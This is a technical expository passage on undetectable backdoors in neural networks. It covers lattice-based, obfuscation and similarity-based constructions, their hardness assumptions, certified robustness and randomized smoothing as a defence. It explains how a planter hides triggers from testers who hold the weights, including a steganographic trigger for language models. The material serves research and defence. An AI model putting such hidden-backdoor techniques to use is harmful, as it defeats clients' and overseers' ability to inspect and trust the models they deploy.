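The key as described so far has length 2√d and changes every coordinate. With d = 1,000,000, its length is 2,000, which is far too large to count as a small edit. The planter therefore hides the pattern in a random subset of k = d^(1/c) coordinates, for some whole number c, and fills the other coordinates of each gᵢ with normally distributed random numbers. The key is zero outside the subset. This doesn't weaken the proof in principle, because anyone with samples in k dimensions can add the extra normal coordinates and pass the result to the tester.

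The trigger then changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has Euclidean length 2d^(1/2c). For d = 1,000,000 and c = 3, that is at most 100 coordinates and a length of 20. The comparable figure for natural adversarial examples is √d = 1,000.

The figure of 1,000 is a count of coordinates, and the planter's advantage is smaller in Euclidean length. Flipping 1,000 digits in a string of zeros and ones gives a distance of about 32, against 20 for the trigger. The changes to single coordinates are also large, since a length of 20 spread over 100 coordinates is about 2 for each, and this ratio is the same for every c. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, adding the key will almost certainly push some of them out of range, and a client who checks the range would reject the image. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing any list of real numbers as an input.

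A smaller trigger also weakens the security guarantee. The proof derives the secrecy of the key from lattice problems in k dimensions. In this example k is 100, and existing software can find the shortest vectors of 100-dimensional lattices. A tester would still have to work out which 100 of the million coordinates matter, but the proof doesn't rely on that difficulty. With c = 2, the dimension and the number of changed coordinates both rise to 1,000, which is √d. The theorem holds for every c as d grows, but for inputs of realistic size the planter can't choose the size of the trigger and the strength of the guarantee independently.

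### One triggered input reveals the key

The backdoor is always activated by adding the same v to an application, so a customer who subtracts their original application from the cleaned one obtains v and can add it to anyone else's. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is fully replicable.

A single such pair also lets the bank detect the backdoor. The bank can compute the inner product of each gᵢ with the difference between the two applications. If all the results are close to half-integers, the first layer was not sampled honestly. The bank could then remove the trigger's effect by retraining the last layer with the affected coordinates fixed at zero. White-box undetectability only covers a tester who has the model and the training data but has never seen the backdoor in use.

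Proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program on the agreed data doesn't help the bank either, unless it also covers the random numbers.

### The ReLU variant

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second construction with a more common kind of unit, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The honest classifier draws normal vectors gᵢ, averages ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over all units, and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. The planter gives the gᵢ more variance, 1 + θ instead of 1, along a secret direction s with only k non-zero coordinates, where k grows more slowly than √d. The trigger adds λs to the input. For an input of length 1 that is perpendicular to s, with θ = 1 and λ = 2, the standard deviation of ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ rises from 1 to 3, and the average output rises from 0.40 to 1.20. Because the trigger raises the average, it can only turn −1 into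 +1. The secret direction accounts for only part of the rise. The average is proportional to the length of the input, so the same edit would raise it to 0.89 in an honest network. Detecting the extra variance is a form of the sparse PCA problem, the search for a direction of high variance that involves few coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a proof and present the construction to show that their approach is general.

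### Obfuscation for deeper networks

Both random-feature constructions apply to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and suggested obfuscation as a natural way to achieve this. An obfuscator rewrites a program into one that computes the same function and uses similar computing resources but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

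Goldwasser and colleagues considered this guarantee too weak. A backdoored model and an honest one differ on triggered inputs, so the guarantee does not apply to them directly. An obfuscated network also looks nothing like a normally trained one. Kalavasis and colleagues, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, removed the second obstacle by changing what counts as honest training. Their honest trainer may use any method to train a network of any depth, but must obfuscate it before release. They showed how to obfuscate a network by translating it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscating the circuit and translating the result back.

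Their theorem assumes one-way functions as well as obfuscation. One-way functions make it possible to build a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The following argument shows how this closes the gap between models that compute different functions:

1. Add a check to the honest model h. It passes only if one part of the input contains a password p with G(p) = r, for a fixed string r of 2n bits, and another part contains a valid digital signature on the rest.
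2. Choose r at random. There are 2²ⁿ possible strings, and G can produce at most 2ⁿ of them, so with overwhelming probability no password exists. The check never passes, and the enlarged program computes exactly the same function as h. Once obfuscated, the two are indistinguishable (after padding h to the same size).
3. Now pick a secret password p and set r = G(p). A tester who noticed this replacement would be able to tell the output of G from random bits.

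The program in the third step has a working backdoor, but nobody without the password can efficiently distinguish it from the obfuscated honest model. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, because Snoogle's customers can read the password in their own cleaned applications but cannot sign new applications. The password and the signature fit into the least significant digits of the input, so no coordinate changes by much.

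The theorem applies only if the client accepts obfuscated models as normal. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that vendors have good reasons to obfuscate, since readable weights can expose trade secrets and private training data. But obfuscation also hides most of what a client could learn from the weights. A bank that holds an obfuscated network can learn little more than one that can only send queries, even if the network has no backdoor. In the random-feature construction, the pattern stays hidden even though the weights are not obfuscated.

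The method is also far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave heuristic obfuscators, which come without proofs, to later work. They also leave open whether something weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a candidate obfuscator that rests on well-studied assumptions. A large quantum computer could break one of these assumptions, which concerns pairings on elliptic curves, so this candidate would not give the planter lasting protection.

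Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Text has no least significant digits in which to store a password, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that still reads normally. The planter uses this function to rewrite a prompt so that it carries the hidden data.

### The lattice assumption after November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible. Whether it affects the backdoor depends on the kind of lattice. In the simplest structured lattices, shifting the coordinates of any lattice vector by one place and changing the sign of the coordinate that wraps around gives another lattice vector. A vector with n coordinates can therefore represent n vectors, which keeps cryptographic keys short. Module lattices combine several such blocks,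 and the number of blocks is the rank. Unstructured lattices don't have this symmetry.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, writes that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this structure and treated both kinds of lattice as equally hard. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as about n^(O(log n)) for blocks of size n and a fixed rank. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If n = 1,000 and the exponent is log₂ n, it is about 2¹⁰⁰, while the exponential 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

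The backdoor relies on a hardness assumption about arbitrary lattices, which a fast algorithm for structured lattices does not contradict. A successful tester would yield a fast algorithm for every lattice, so the proof holds as long as the hardest lattices remain hard. There is also no obvious way to extend Anthropic's method to arbitrary lattices. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update by Scott Aaronson noting that the method's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. An arbitrary lattice has no blocks larger than a single coordinate, so its rank equals its dimension, and a running time exponential in the rank is no improvement on known methods.

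Anthropic's result does not appear to cover general lattices, although the paper's title also mentions "integral lattices", a class that includes lattices whose vectors have whole-number coordinates. According to CIRG, Anthropic told the group that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, which a fast quantum method for general lattices would have broken. Anthropic also reported no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, described the generic problems as "apparently still standing".

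CIRG went further and counted the findings as "meaningful evidence in support" of unstructured lattices, because some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the lattices' theoretical foundation. The weight a failed search deserves depends on how hard Anthropic's model tried to attack unstructured systems. CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

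Some cryptographers distrusted structured lattices well before November. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objected to security proofs for a structured relative of Learning With Errors because they rely on the hardness of problems on ideal lattices, the most symmetrical kind, and attacks had already damaged that assumption too much in its view. The reduction by Bruna and colleagues starts from arbitrary lattices, so it avoids that objection. A planter who used the black-box construction with a standard signature scheme such as ML-DSA would be more exposed, since ML-DSA depends on module lattices. The danger is still remote for now, as CIRG estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA.

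Two other announcements targeted the general problems directly, and both failed. Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) presented a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices, with approximation factors of about n^4.5, but Chen withdrew the claim after an error was found. Simon's *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) instead approached them through a problem about hidden symmetries. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August 2026 Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm itself cannot work, so correcting Simon's analysis would not save it. Either result, if correct, would have made the hypothesis false.

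A different threat came in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive attacks from this result, mainly on structured problems but also on some unstructured ones. These attacks are slower than quasi-polynomial ones, so they do not contradict a hypothesis about polynomial time, and they currently have no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits into any computer's memory.

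The hypothesis only excludes polynomial-time algorithms, so even a quasi-polynomial algorithm for all lattices would not refute it. But a planter would then need much larger keys, and therefore larger triggers, for the same security. A fast lattice algorithm would not necessarily give the bank a test, because the reduction shows only that finding the pattern is at least as hard as the lattice problems, and it might be harder. The bank would still need a method that works on the weights.

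### The assumption behind the ReLU variant

The ReLU construction depends on the planted clique problem, so the results on lattices do not apply to it. The problem starts with a graph of N points in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. The graph is then either left alone or changed by choosing a group of points at random and joining all the pairs within it. The task is to tell which happened. In an unchanged graph of a million points, the largest group with all pairs joined has fewer than 40 members, so a planted group of 500 would be unmistakable to anyone who could search all the groups. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect the planted group when its size grows more slowly than √N, which is 1,000 in this example.

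This conjecture is weaker support than the lattice hypothesis for two reasons. First, it concerns random graphs, so an algorithm that worked only on typical graphs would refute it, whereas refuting the lattice hypothesis requires an algorithm that also handles the hardest cases. Second, finding a planted clique is never exponentially hard. One can check every group of slightly more than 2 log₂ N points, which takes quasi-polynomial time, and then extend any group that is fully joined. Anthropic's algorithm brought some structured lattice problems down to this level of difficulty, which planted clique has always had.

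## What the proofs show about imitating a robust model

A hidden backdoor does the most harm in a model that the client believes to be robust. Goldwasser and colleagues claim that if a training method always yields robust models and has an undetectable backdoor, a planter can produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones, even though a small change to any input flips its answer. They add that this reasoning covers any robust training method invented in the future.

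The claim follows from the definition of undetectability, because a robustness test is one kind of tester. If a search for adversarial examples succeeds on 1% of honest models, it also succeeds on 1% of backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference. The same holds for the usual measure, accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under known attacks. *LiST* (2026) points out that this is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since the attacks may miss the worst case. On a backdoored model, accuracy under attack could be 70% while true robust accuracy is 0%, because every input has a trigger.

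A backdoored model falsely appears robust only if the honest models it imitates are robust within a radius at least as large as the trigger. In the earlier example with 10,000 digits, the score is the number of ones minus 5,000, divided by 100. Anyone can move it from −1 to +1 with 200 flips, so a signature trigger of up to 513 flips does not make the model less robust than it looked. With 4,000,000 digits, the score is the number of ones minus 2,000,000, divided by 2,000. Now 513 flips move an honest score by at most 0.26, but the planter's trigger can set the backdoored model's score to −1 or +1, so this model would falsely appear robust.

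### Signatures and robust training

The signature backdoor meets the condition for every robust training method if the trigger fits within the radius, but only against testers who just submit queries. A client who reads the weights may notice the signature check, so the backdoored model imitates only the behaviour of a robust model.

The simpler parity check gives a version of this result that needs no cryptographic assumption. Suppose that some procedure makes q queries to a model and then declares it robust or not, and that it accepts an honest model with probability p. It must then accept the backdoored version with probability at least p − q/2ⁿ, which for n = 2048 is practically p. Queries alone therefore cannot establish that a delivered model is robust, however much computing time the client has. (Smoothing needs only queries too, but its guarantee is for the altered model.)

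The obfuscation method of Kalavasis and colleagues extends the claim to testers who have all the weights, and it also works with any robust training method. If the client accepts obfuscated models as normal, the method is a complete example of the claim in its strongest form.

### Random features and natural adversarial examples

The random-feature backdoor is also undetectable to a tester who has all the weights, and it does not need obfuscation. However, Goldwasser and colleagues concede that learning with random features is "not impervious to natural adversarial examples". They cite evidence from 2021 that networks with random hidden layers resist attacks better than others, but this does not establish that the honest network is robust to perturbations no longer than the trigger.

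A short calculation suggests that the model is not robust to changes as large as the trigger. A random step of length 1 changes the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ in each feature by a roughly normal amount, with a standard deviation of 1, equal to a full period of the cosine wave. Averaged over all such steps, the score shrinks to exp(−2π²), or about 3 × 10⁻⁹, of its original value. So unless the scores at distance 1 from an input are all very close to zero, many of them have the opposite sign to the input's own score. The trigger is at least twice as long as these steps, and its length was 20 in the example with a million coordinates. Rescaling the inputs would not help, because the trigger's length is fixed relative to the period of the waves.

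A certificate for the last layer does not change this. It guarantees that the label stays the same under small changes to the features, but moving the input by a distance of 1 makes the features practically unrelated to the original ones.

The calculation is consistent with Christ and Gunn's observation that people without the key can do better than someone who has it. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude from it that the backdoor's strength, in a sense defined below, is less than one. The honest networks also have adversarial examples within the trigger's length, so the backdoored networks do not imitate a robust model.

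The ReLU variant has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, the trigger also flips an honest network's output if the threshold is between 0.40 and 0.89.

The 2022 constructions for unobfuscated networks either imitate a robust model or hide the backdoor from a client who reads the weights, but none does both.

### What a certificate rules out

For some training methods, no construction can offer both. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant roadblock" to certifying that a given classifier is robust. Their definitions also imply a limit in the other direction, which they do not state. The argument, an inference from those definitions, concerns a certifier, an efficient program that reads a model's weights and looks for a certificate of robustness within radius r:

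1. Assume that the certifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a model that some change of size up to r can flip.
2. Assume that it accepts the honest models of some training method with probability p.
3. A backdoored model with triggers of size up to r is not robust within r, so the certifier always rejects it.
4. The certifier is therefore a tester with advantage p. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, p must be negligible.

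A training method whose models come with checkable certificates therefore cannot have a white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers inside the certified radius. If a robust method has such a backdoor, no efficient and sound certifier can accept more than a negligible share of its models, even though they are all robust. If the certifier errs with probability δ, its advantage is still at least p − δ.

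This does not contradict the theorem that every training method has a signature backdoor, because that theorem covers only testers who can do nothing but query the model. If the bank can query Snoogle's server but doesn't have the model's weights, it cannot run the certifier.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified robustness, that robustness and certifiability are independent properties. Some models are hard to fool, but there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier can have the opposite problem. The distance from any input to its boundary is easy to compute, but if those distances are small, the classifier is easy to fool.

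Without special training, a client cannot count on being able to verify whatever network arrives. A complete verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves that the network is robust within that radius of the input or returns a counterexample. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks. NP-completeness means only that some networks are hard to verify, but the signature backdoor gives a way to produce hard ones at will. If the original model is robust around an input, every counterexample for the backdoored model contains a valid signature. A complete verifier that worked efficiently on such networks could therefore be used to forge signatures. Practical verifiers are incomplete and may answer "unknown", in which case the client still doesn't know whether the network is robust.

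### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

The simplest certificates use the Lipschitz constant. Suppose that a network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If F₁ and F₂ are the two highest scores for an input, and L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, then no change shorter than

(F₁ − F₂) / (√2 · L)

can alter the decision. The factor √2 appears because the gap between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list of scores as a whole. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the certified radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes one run of the network.

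Because the bank's score is a single number between −1 and +1, one guarantee covers all applications. Whatever the current score, either −1 or +1 is at least 1 away, so a backdoor that can reach both must be able to move the score by at least 1. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.01, this requires a trigger of length 100 or more.

The client can compute L from the weights without trusting the trainer. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A ReLU layer's constant is at most 1. The whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but for networks trained in the usual way this product is far too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers can double the length of some vector, the bound is 2³², or about 4 billion, even if the network never stretches any input that much.

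Researchers therefore build networks whose layers all have a constant of 1, usually from orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A trainer can add a penalty that makes the weights approximately orthogonal, compute the weights by a formula that always gives a suitable matrix, or use an optimizer that moves only among orthogonal matrices. Whichever method was used, a client should compute the singular values of the weights it received, since a planter could falsely claim that they are orthogonal. The trainer must also reward large gaps between the scores, or the certificates will be correct but close to zero.

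### How large certified radii are

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks up to two billion weights. They tested the networks on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes. The radii below are Euclidean lengths, with colour values between 0 and 1.

| Images | Certified radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
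|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained models, and aiming for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. The best earlier model of this kind certified 14.2% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.

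A radius of 1 is small, since changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 reaches it, but some planted triggers are smaller still. If Snoogle hid a 512-bit signature and its extra bit in the last binary digit of 513 colour values, each value would change by at most 1/255 and the trigger's length would be at most 0.09, which is less than the smallest radius in the table. A backdoored model with such triggers for every picture could not certify any picture at radius 0.14, while an honest ImageNet model certifies at least 41%. The chance that the honest model would fail to certify any of 50 random pictures is about 3 × 10⁻¹², so a client could quickly tell the two models apart. The random-feature triggers have a length of at least 2, which is more than every radius in the table.

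The certificate is also only a partial barrier because about 16% of the ImageNet pictures are classified correctly but have no certificate at radius 0.14, and a planter who is content to flip only some inputs could aim at those. The bank can protect individual decisions by computing the certificate for each application as it arrives. If the decision is certified, no edit within the radius can have changed it, because the certificate rules out a different answer for any input that close, including the original application. The bank could send uncertified applications to a loan officer.

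A certificate also doesn't show whether the decision is right. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. The method does not yet extend to the transformer networks behind today's language models. Their central component, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

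### A backdoor that makes distant inputs look alike

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change, but the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues works by making the output change too little.

The networks in these proofs take a list of n whole numbers from a bounded range. The first layer multiplies this list by an m × n matrix A, where m is much smaller than n. An honest trainer fills A with independent standard normal numbers and never adjusts them. The trainer can train the later layers in any way that keeps them bi-Lipschitz. This means that, for two positive bounds α and β, the distance between any two final outputs is at least α times and at most β times the distance between the first-layer outputs that produced them.

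The key is a random string z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The planter draws the rows of A so that each is almost perpendicular to z, which makes Az almost zero. Adding z to an input then has hardly any effect after the first layer:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers as before. They stretch distances by a factor of at most β, so their output is nearly the same too. With an honest matrix, adding a string chosen in advance would typically move the first layer's output by √(mn), which is 448 for n = 784 and m = 256.

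Although this trigger cannot turn a refusal into an approval, it could help someone evade or mislead a system that compares outputs, such as one that searches for matches to a known picture. Bogdanov and colleagues mention both false negatives and false positives as possible harms.

A Lipschitz limit cannot exclude such a backdoor, because it caps how far apart two outputs can be, and this backdoor makes them too close. The upper and lower bounds both help the planter. The upper bound β ensures that a near-match after the first layer is still a near-match at the output. The lower bound α is needed to prove that outsiders cannot find near-matches. It ensures that two inputs with nearly equal final outputs also have nearly equal outputs after the first layer, where finding such a pair is provably hard.

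### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as the ratio of two distances, δ₁/δ₀. Someone with the key can take any input and find a different input whose output is within δ₀ of the first one's. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The key gives its holder extra power only if the ratio exceeds 1.

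Up to constant factors, the two bounds are

δ₀ ≤ β · √(mn) / 2^(n/m) and δ₁ ≥ α / m^ε,

where ε can be any positive number. (The published theorem prints both bounds smaller by a factor of √n, which cancels in the ratio.) The strength is therefore at least about

(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2 + ε)).

The exponential term dominates when the first layer compresses strongly. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, while √n · √m is about 32,000. Deep networks lose some of this strength because of their activations. The leaky ReLU, a common activation, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can reduce α by a factor of 100. Over 32 layers, α can fall by a factor of up to 10⁶⁴, which still leaves a strength above 10²³⁰ if the weight matrices stretch all directions equally. When the first layer has only one row, the strength is close to 2ⁿ.

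The bound on δ₁ assumes that lattice problems are hard in the worst case, but the proof that the backdoor is hidden does not need this assumption. In the 2022 random-feature construction, only the proof that the backdoor is hidden relies on the lattice assumption.

### The small trace that the planter leaves

The tampered matrix differs slightly from an honest one. The planter fixes the component of each row along z close to zero, so a row has only n − 1 freely varying components instead of n. The squares of all the entries of A therefore add up to about mn − m on average, instead of mn. In the example above the difference is 1,000, but the sum varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 45,000. Adding up the squares is thus a quick test, but nearly useless on a single model. A client would need to average the sums from about 20,000 independently tampered models for the difference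 to reach three standard deviations of that average.

No other test does much better, since any tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), which is roughly 3% in this example. The planter draws each matrix with its honest probability multiplied by a factor proportional to the number of suitable strings z for that matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little among honestly drawn matrices, so the planted and honest distributions are close.

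The proof also implies that suitable strings exist in almost every honest matrix. The key therefore gives the planter knowledge of a weakness that honest networks also have, rather than creating a new one. Nobody else can find this weakness efficiently.

Any backdoor that stays hidden from testers with all the weights and unlimited time must be of this kind. Such a tester could search exhaustively for the weakness, so if backdoored models had it and honest ones did not, the tester could always tell them apart. To imitate truly robust models, a planter must therefore rely on limits to the client's computing time or access to the weights.

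### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tested their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. Its fixed first layer compresses the 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, and a penalty during training limits how much the later layers stretch their input. A linear classifier using these embeddings classified about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

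To trigger the backdoor, they added an enlarged copy of z to a picture, lightening some pixels and darkening others. They first had to make all pictures greyer to keep every pixel within the permitted range, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, adding the trigger to a picture of an ankle boot moved its embedding far less than replacing the boot with another ankle boot did.

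They call this a proof of concept, and it is outside the range where the theorem guarantees anything. For n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, while √n · √m is 448, so the guaranteed strength is below 1. The bound on the detection advantage, √(m/n), is 0.57 before constant factors. The planter can make the two embeddings much closer than the theorem requires, but how this affects detection at these sizes is an open question.

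The model also had to output embeddings. A classifier with ten outputs would have to compress its data again in a later layer, which would violate the lower bound on stretch. Near-matches would also mean little in a classifier, since it should give any two boots the same label.

A separate test measured how well three known algorithms perform without the key, on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The key, a planted string, gave first-layer outputs of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best strings the algorithms found gave 0.03 to 0.13. The key's outputs were thus shorter by a factor of several hundred million. The statistical guarantee no longer holds at such extreme settings. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient testers would still fail to detect the tampering, but they have no proof. A standard test for normality found nothing suspicious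 in the rows of a tampered matrix.

An honest trainer could use the same construction to prove authorship by publishing z. Anyone could then check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have found such a string efficiently. Publishing z reveals the key, so the proof works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that it could be made reusable with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

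## The theorem that noise removes small triggers

The Lipschitz certificates described above only work for networks that someone built to have a small Lipschitz constant. Smoothing gives any model a small constant, and the client only has to send queries. For each application, the bank makes many copies, adds independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, sends the noisy copies to Snoogle's model and averages the scores. If h is the delivered model and t is a random noise vector, the smoothed model is

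H(x) = the average of h(x + t) over all t.

A trigger moves the input from x to x′. If that step is much shorter than σ, the noisy copies of x′ cover almost the same region as the noisy copies of x. The model's average outputs over the two sets of copies are then almost equal, whatever it outputs at individual points in that region.

### Smoothing a model that one trusts

Researchers first used noise as a defence without proofs. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues then derived a guarantee from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomized output can reveal about any single record, and Bai Li and colleagues strengthened it with tools from information theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible guarantee of this kind. Their smoothed classifier takes a vote instead of an average: it returns the class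 that the original classifier chooses most often on the noisy copies. With two classes, if the winner's share of the vote is p, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, a share of 80% gives a radius of 0.42, and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

The proof works from the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winner a share p of the vote at x, the winner's share falls fastest in a given direction when the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. After a move of length r in that direction, the winner's share under this classifier is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below the stated radius. Because such a classifier exists, the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

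This guarantee holds for every classifier, including a malicious one, but it only concerns stability. The smoothed answer is correct only if the original classifier is right on most of the noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy pictures. At moderately high noise levels, noisy photographs are very unlike clean ones, so a network trained only on clean ones may misclassify them.

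Someone who trains their own network can reasonably assume that it is mostly right near an input. The bank can't assume this about Snoogle's model, so it can count the votes but can't tell whether the majority is right. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a planter can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without a noticeable loss of overall accuracy.

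A second obstacle is that the geometric limit on yes/no classifiers also applies to the smoothed classifier, which still answers yes or no. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged. The majority rule on 10,000 digits is linear, and a string with 5,050 ones is a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from its boundary, since lowering every digit by 0.005 reaches the boundary. The radius for that string is therefore 0.5 at every noise level.

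### What the 2022 theorem assumes

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the first obstacle by making their assumptions about the ground truth f, which the planter doesn't control. They avoid the second by working with scores instead of yes/no answers. They call the procedure immunization, and their theorem has three conditions:

- The scores of the model and the values of f lie between −1 and +1.
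- The ground truth has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in Euclidean distance.
- The inputs are uniformly distributed over a region U whose volume is finite and not zero.

Let err(h) be the average of |h(x) − f(x)| over random inputs. Then for every σ > 0,

|H(x) − H(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖ and

err(H) ≤ err(h) + 2Lσ√d.

The number e√2 is about 3.84. More noise improves the first bound and worsens the second.

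The first inequality requires only the limit on the model's scores, which the bank can enforce by cutting off anything outside the range, and no assumption about the ground truth or the data. The other two conditions are needed only for the second inequality, and a client who doubts them can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data instead. Goldwasser and colleagues call immunization "safe to test empirically" for this reason. If the test goes badly, the model is useless at that noise level, but the protection against small triggers still holds.

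### Why the smoothed score changes slowly

The first inequality follows from the overlap of two bell curves. A noisy copy of x lands at a point s with density φ(s − x), where φ is the density of the noise. So H(x) and H(y) are averages of the same values h(s) with different weights. No h(s) is larger than 1 in size, which gives

|H(x) − H(y)| ≤ ∫ |φ(s − x) − φ(s − y)| ds.

The model has dropped out of the right-hand side. What remains measures how much the two clouds of noise fail to overlap. They differ only along the line through x and y, so it is enough to compare two ordinary bell curves whose centres are r = ‖x − y‖ apart. The curves cross halfway between the centres, and the area between them is

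4Φ(r/2σ) − 2.

This is about 0.08 for r = 0.1σ and 0.77 for r = σ. It approaches 2, the full range of the scores, when the clouds hardly overlap. The area grows fastest at r = 0, where its slope is √(2/π)/σ, so

|H(x) − H(y)| ≤ (√(2/π)/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

Since √(2/π) is about 0.80, this constant is almost five times smaller than the one in the theorem. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) obtains it for σ = 1 by bounding the derivative of the smoothed function, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) gives it for any σ. No smaller constant would work for every model, because a model that answers −1 on one side of a flat boundary and +1 on the other has exactly this slope at the boundary once it is smoothed.

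The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues uses a different argument and contains a mistake. They set u = s − x and claim that ‖u + x − y‖² and ‖u‖² differ by at most ‖x − y‖². The difference also includes the cross term 2⟨u, x − y⟩, which can be much larger. In one dimension, with u = 10 and x − y = 1, the two squares are 121 and 100, so they differ by 21, while the claimed bound is 1.

The faulty step gives an intermediate bound of exp(r²/2σ²) − 1, or about 0.005 for r = 0.1σ. The smoothed score of the model with the flat boundary can change by 0.08 over that distance, which violates the bound. The theorem still holds because its final constant is larger than the one from the overlap argument.

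When the score is far from zero, the bank can get a larger radius than the constant alone gives. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* also proves a sharper inequality, from which the radius of Cohen and colleagues follows. Brau and colleagues describe it as a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ that holds after applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability. For scores between −1 and +1, an input with smoothed score s > 0 keeps a positive score under every change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2). This radius is nearly equal to the one from the simpler constant when s is near zero, but at s = 0.9 it is 1.64σ, compared with 1.13σ.

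The overlap argument compares two clouds of the same width, so σ must be the same at x and y. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the certificate to noise levels that vary between inputs, provided the level is constant within a ball around the input being certified.

### How many queries the average takes

Nobody can compute H exactly for a large network, but an average over random copies comes close. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers strays from its mean, k queries give an estimate within a of H(x) with probability at least

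1 − 2·exp(−a²k/2).

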